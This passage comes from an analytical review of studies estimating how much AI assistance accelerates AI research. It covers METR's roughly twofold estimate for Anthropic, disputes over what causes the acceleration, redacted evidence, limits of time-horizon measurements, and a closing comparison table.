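The match is less impressive than it looks, because the square root estimates the gain across all of a researcher's work, while METR measured one engineering task. The 3.2-fold rise in code is a better comparison for such a task, and it is well above 1.8. But Anthropic's staff had months of practice and may have run more agents at once, and some of the extra code may be of little use. Both measurements show a substantial gain from the newer models over the older ones, but they differ on its size.

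### The pace of progress at Anthropic

Anthropic's own estimates of its acceleration were lower than Kwa's. In April 2026, it described AI's effect on its overall progress as well short of a doubling. This doesn't contradict Kwa's estimate, which covers only the researchers. Ryan Greenblatt's rough formula implies that a researcher uplift of 2.83 makes the company 1.77 times as fast if computing power stays the same.

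Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises a study METR did inside Anthropic to measure how fast the company is improving its models. Over 11 weeks, METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time workers interviewed around 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. METR compared how fast scores rose after October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025. The newer rate was 1.9 times the older one, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

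Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. This may be because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the company's recent gains look too large, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests. METR's overall judgement was "around twice", but it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

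The result covers well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how closely it tracks broader abilities. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported, without this qualification, that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year before.

Anthropic's 1.9 also depends on the scale of the index, unlike the pilot's 1.8, which is a ratio of hours. Anthropic's figure compares points gained per year at different levels of performance, so it relies on the assumption that a point near the top of the index represents as much progress as a point lower down.

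#### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI added about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 in the headline figure, and without AI, progress would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause, but thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025.

By Greenblatt's formula, a company progressing 1.7 times as fast with the same computing power needs researchers who work about 2.6 times as fast, which is close to Kwa's central estimate of 2.5. But Kwa's baseline is 2021–2024, when AI helped little with coding, while METR's includes most of 2025, when AI already helped more. If both measured the same thing, METR's figure should be lower.

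The weakest part of the case is the inference that AI assistance caused the faster progress. In a comment on the assessment, nostalgebraist (2024) points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread started in 2024) that OpenAI's models had a similar acceleration in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. AI agents were not yet good enough to have caused that acceleration. Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 was about as large, and could be the same benefit from training models to reason, arriving a year later.

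If nostalgebraist is right, the 1.9 is still a fair measure of Anthropic's pace but a poor measure of uplift. The pilot avoids this problem by using random assignment.

The shape of the rise is also disputed. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that the data also fit well with a single jump when the larger Mythos models arrived, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. A jump from a larger model may not recur, so this reading implies a smaller lasting acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, acknowledges that one jump with no change in pace could explain the results from the public models alone. He argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule out this explanation, and notes that recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

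#### What the redactions hide

Outsiders can't settle these disputes because Anthropic redacted key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details about bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but the public can't check the analysis behind this. METR wrote that readers have to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

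The evidence matters because small differences near a factor of 2 have consequences. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

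METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. None of the measurements described here is precise enough to distinguish 1.9 from 2.

### Measuring what AI can do alone

Ten days before the pilot came out, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's latest results and acknowledged that it is getting harder to measure what AI can do alone.

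The tasks' length is part of the difficulty, because METR's time horizons depend on how long people take to complete tasks. Newsroom America reports that the update added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than its original ones. Timing people soon becomes impractical on such tasks, since a single attempt at a 200-hour task costs $30,000 at $150 an hour and is weak evidence of how long other people would need.

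Errors in the human times make individual models' horizons less reliable than the trend across models. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time of METR's horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, even though the horizons themselves changed a lot. But the trend could also be wrong if METR timed stronger people on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

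The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, while difficulty rose steadily for longer tasks. A model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons grew tenfold. A tenfold longer horizon does not imply a tenfold uplift.

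With open-ended work, the problem is instead that people have to judge the results, as METR's staff did with AI-designed tests. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Such tasks are closer to the judgement that research needs, but the scores depend on who judges the results.

The pilot avoids part of this problem by fixing the hours of human work and measuring how fast the script runs. Researchers could score AI-only runs the same way without knowing how long the task takes an unaided person. They would still have to choose how much computing power and money to give a model working alone, because there would be no active human time to limit.

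The table sets the measurements side by side. The estimates are multiples of each study's own baseline.

| Comparison | People or data | Outcome | Estimate | Main bias or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot: Fable 5 against Opus 4.6 | People working on one fine-tuning script | Active hours to reach the same performance | 1.8 | One task that suits AI agents |
| METR's survey: AI against no AI | 349 technical workers | Value of work, by self-report | 1.4 to 2 | People overestimate gains, and few responded |
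| METR's transcripts: agent against no agent | 5,305 transcripts from METR staff | Productivity gain | Upper bound only | Includes work nobody would do by hand |
| Epoch AI: AI-assisted against unaided work | 41 contributors to Codex | Days with over 24 hours of unaided effort | 8%, up from 2% (not a speed-up) | Language models estimate the effort |
| Nadgir and colleagues: agent against no agent | Attempts to reproduce 20 papers | Time to finish | About 2 | Three-hour limit hides the slowest unaided work |
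| Kwa: spring 2026 against 2021–2024 | Code merged at Anthropic | Researcher uplift, from a model | About 2.5 | Extra code may be wordy or of little use |
| METR on Anthropic: since October 2025 against the 19 months before | Test scores of Anthropic's models | Rate of improvement | 1.9, or 1.4 with all developers | Causes other than AI, and redacted evidence |
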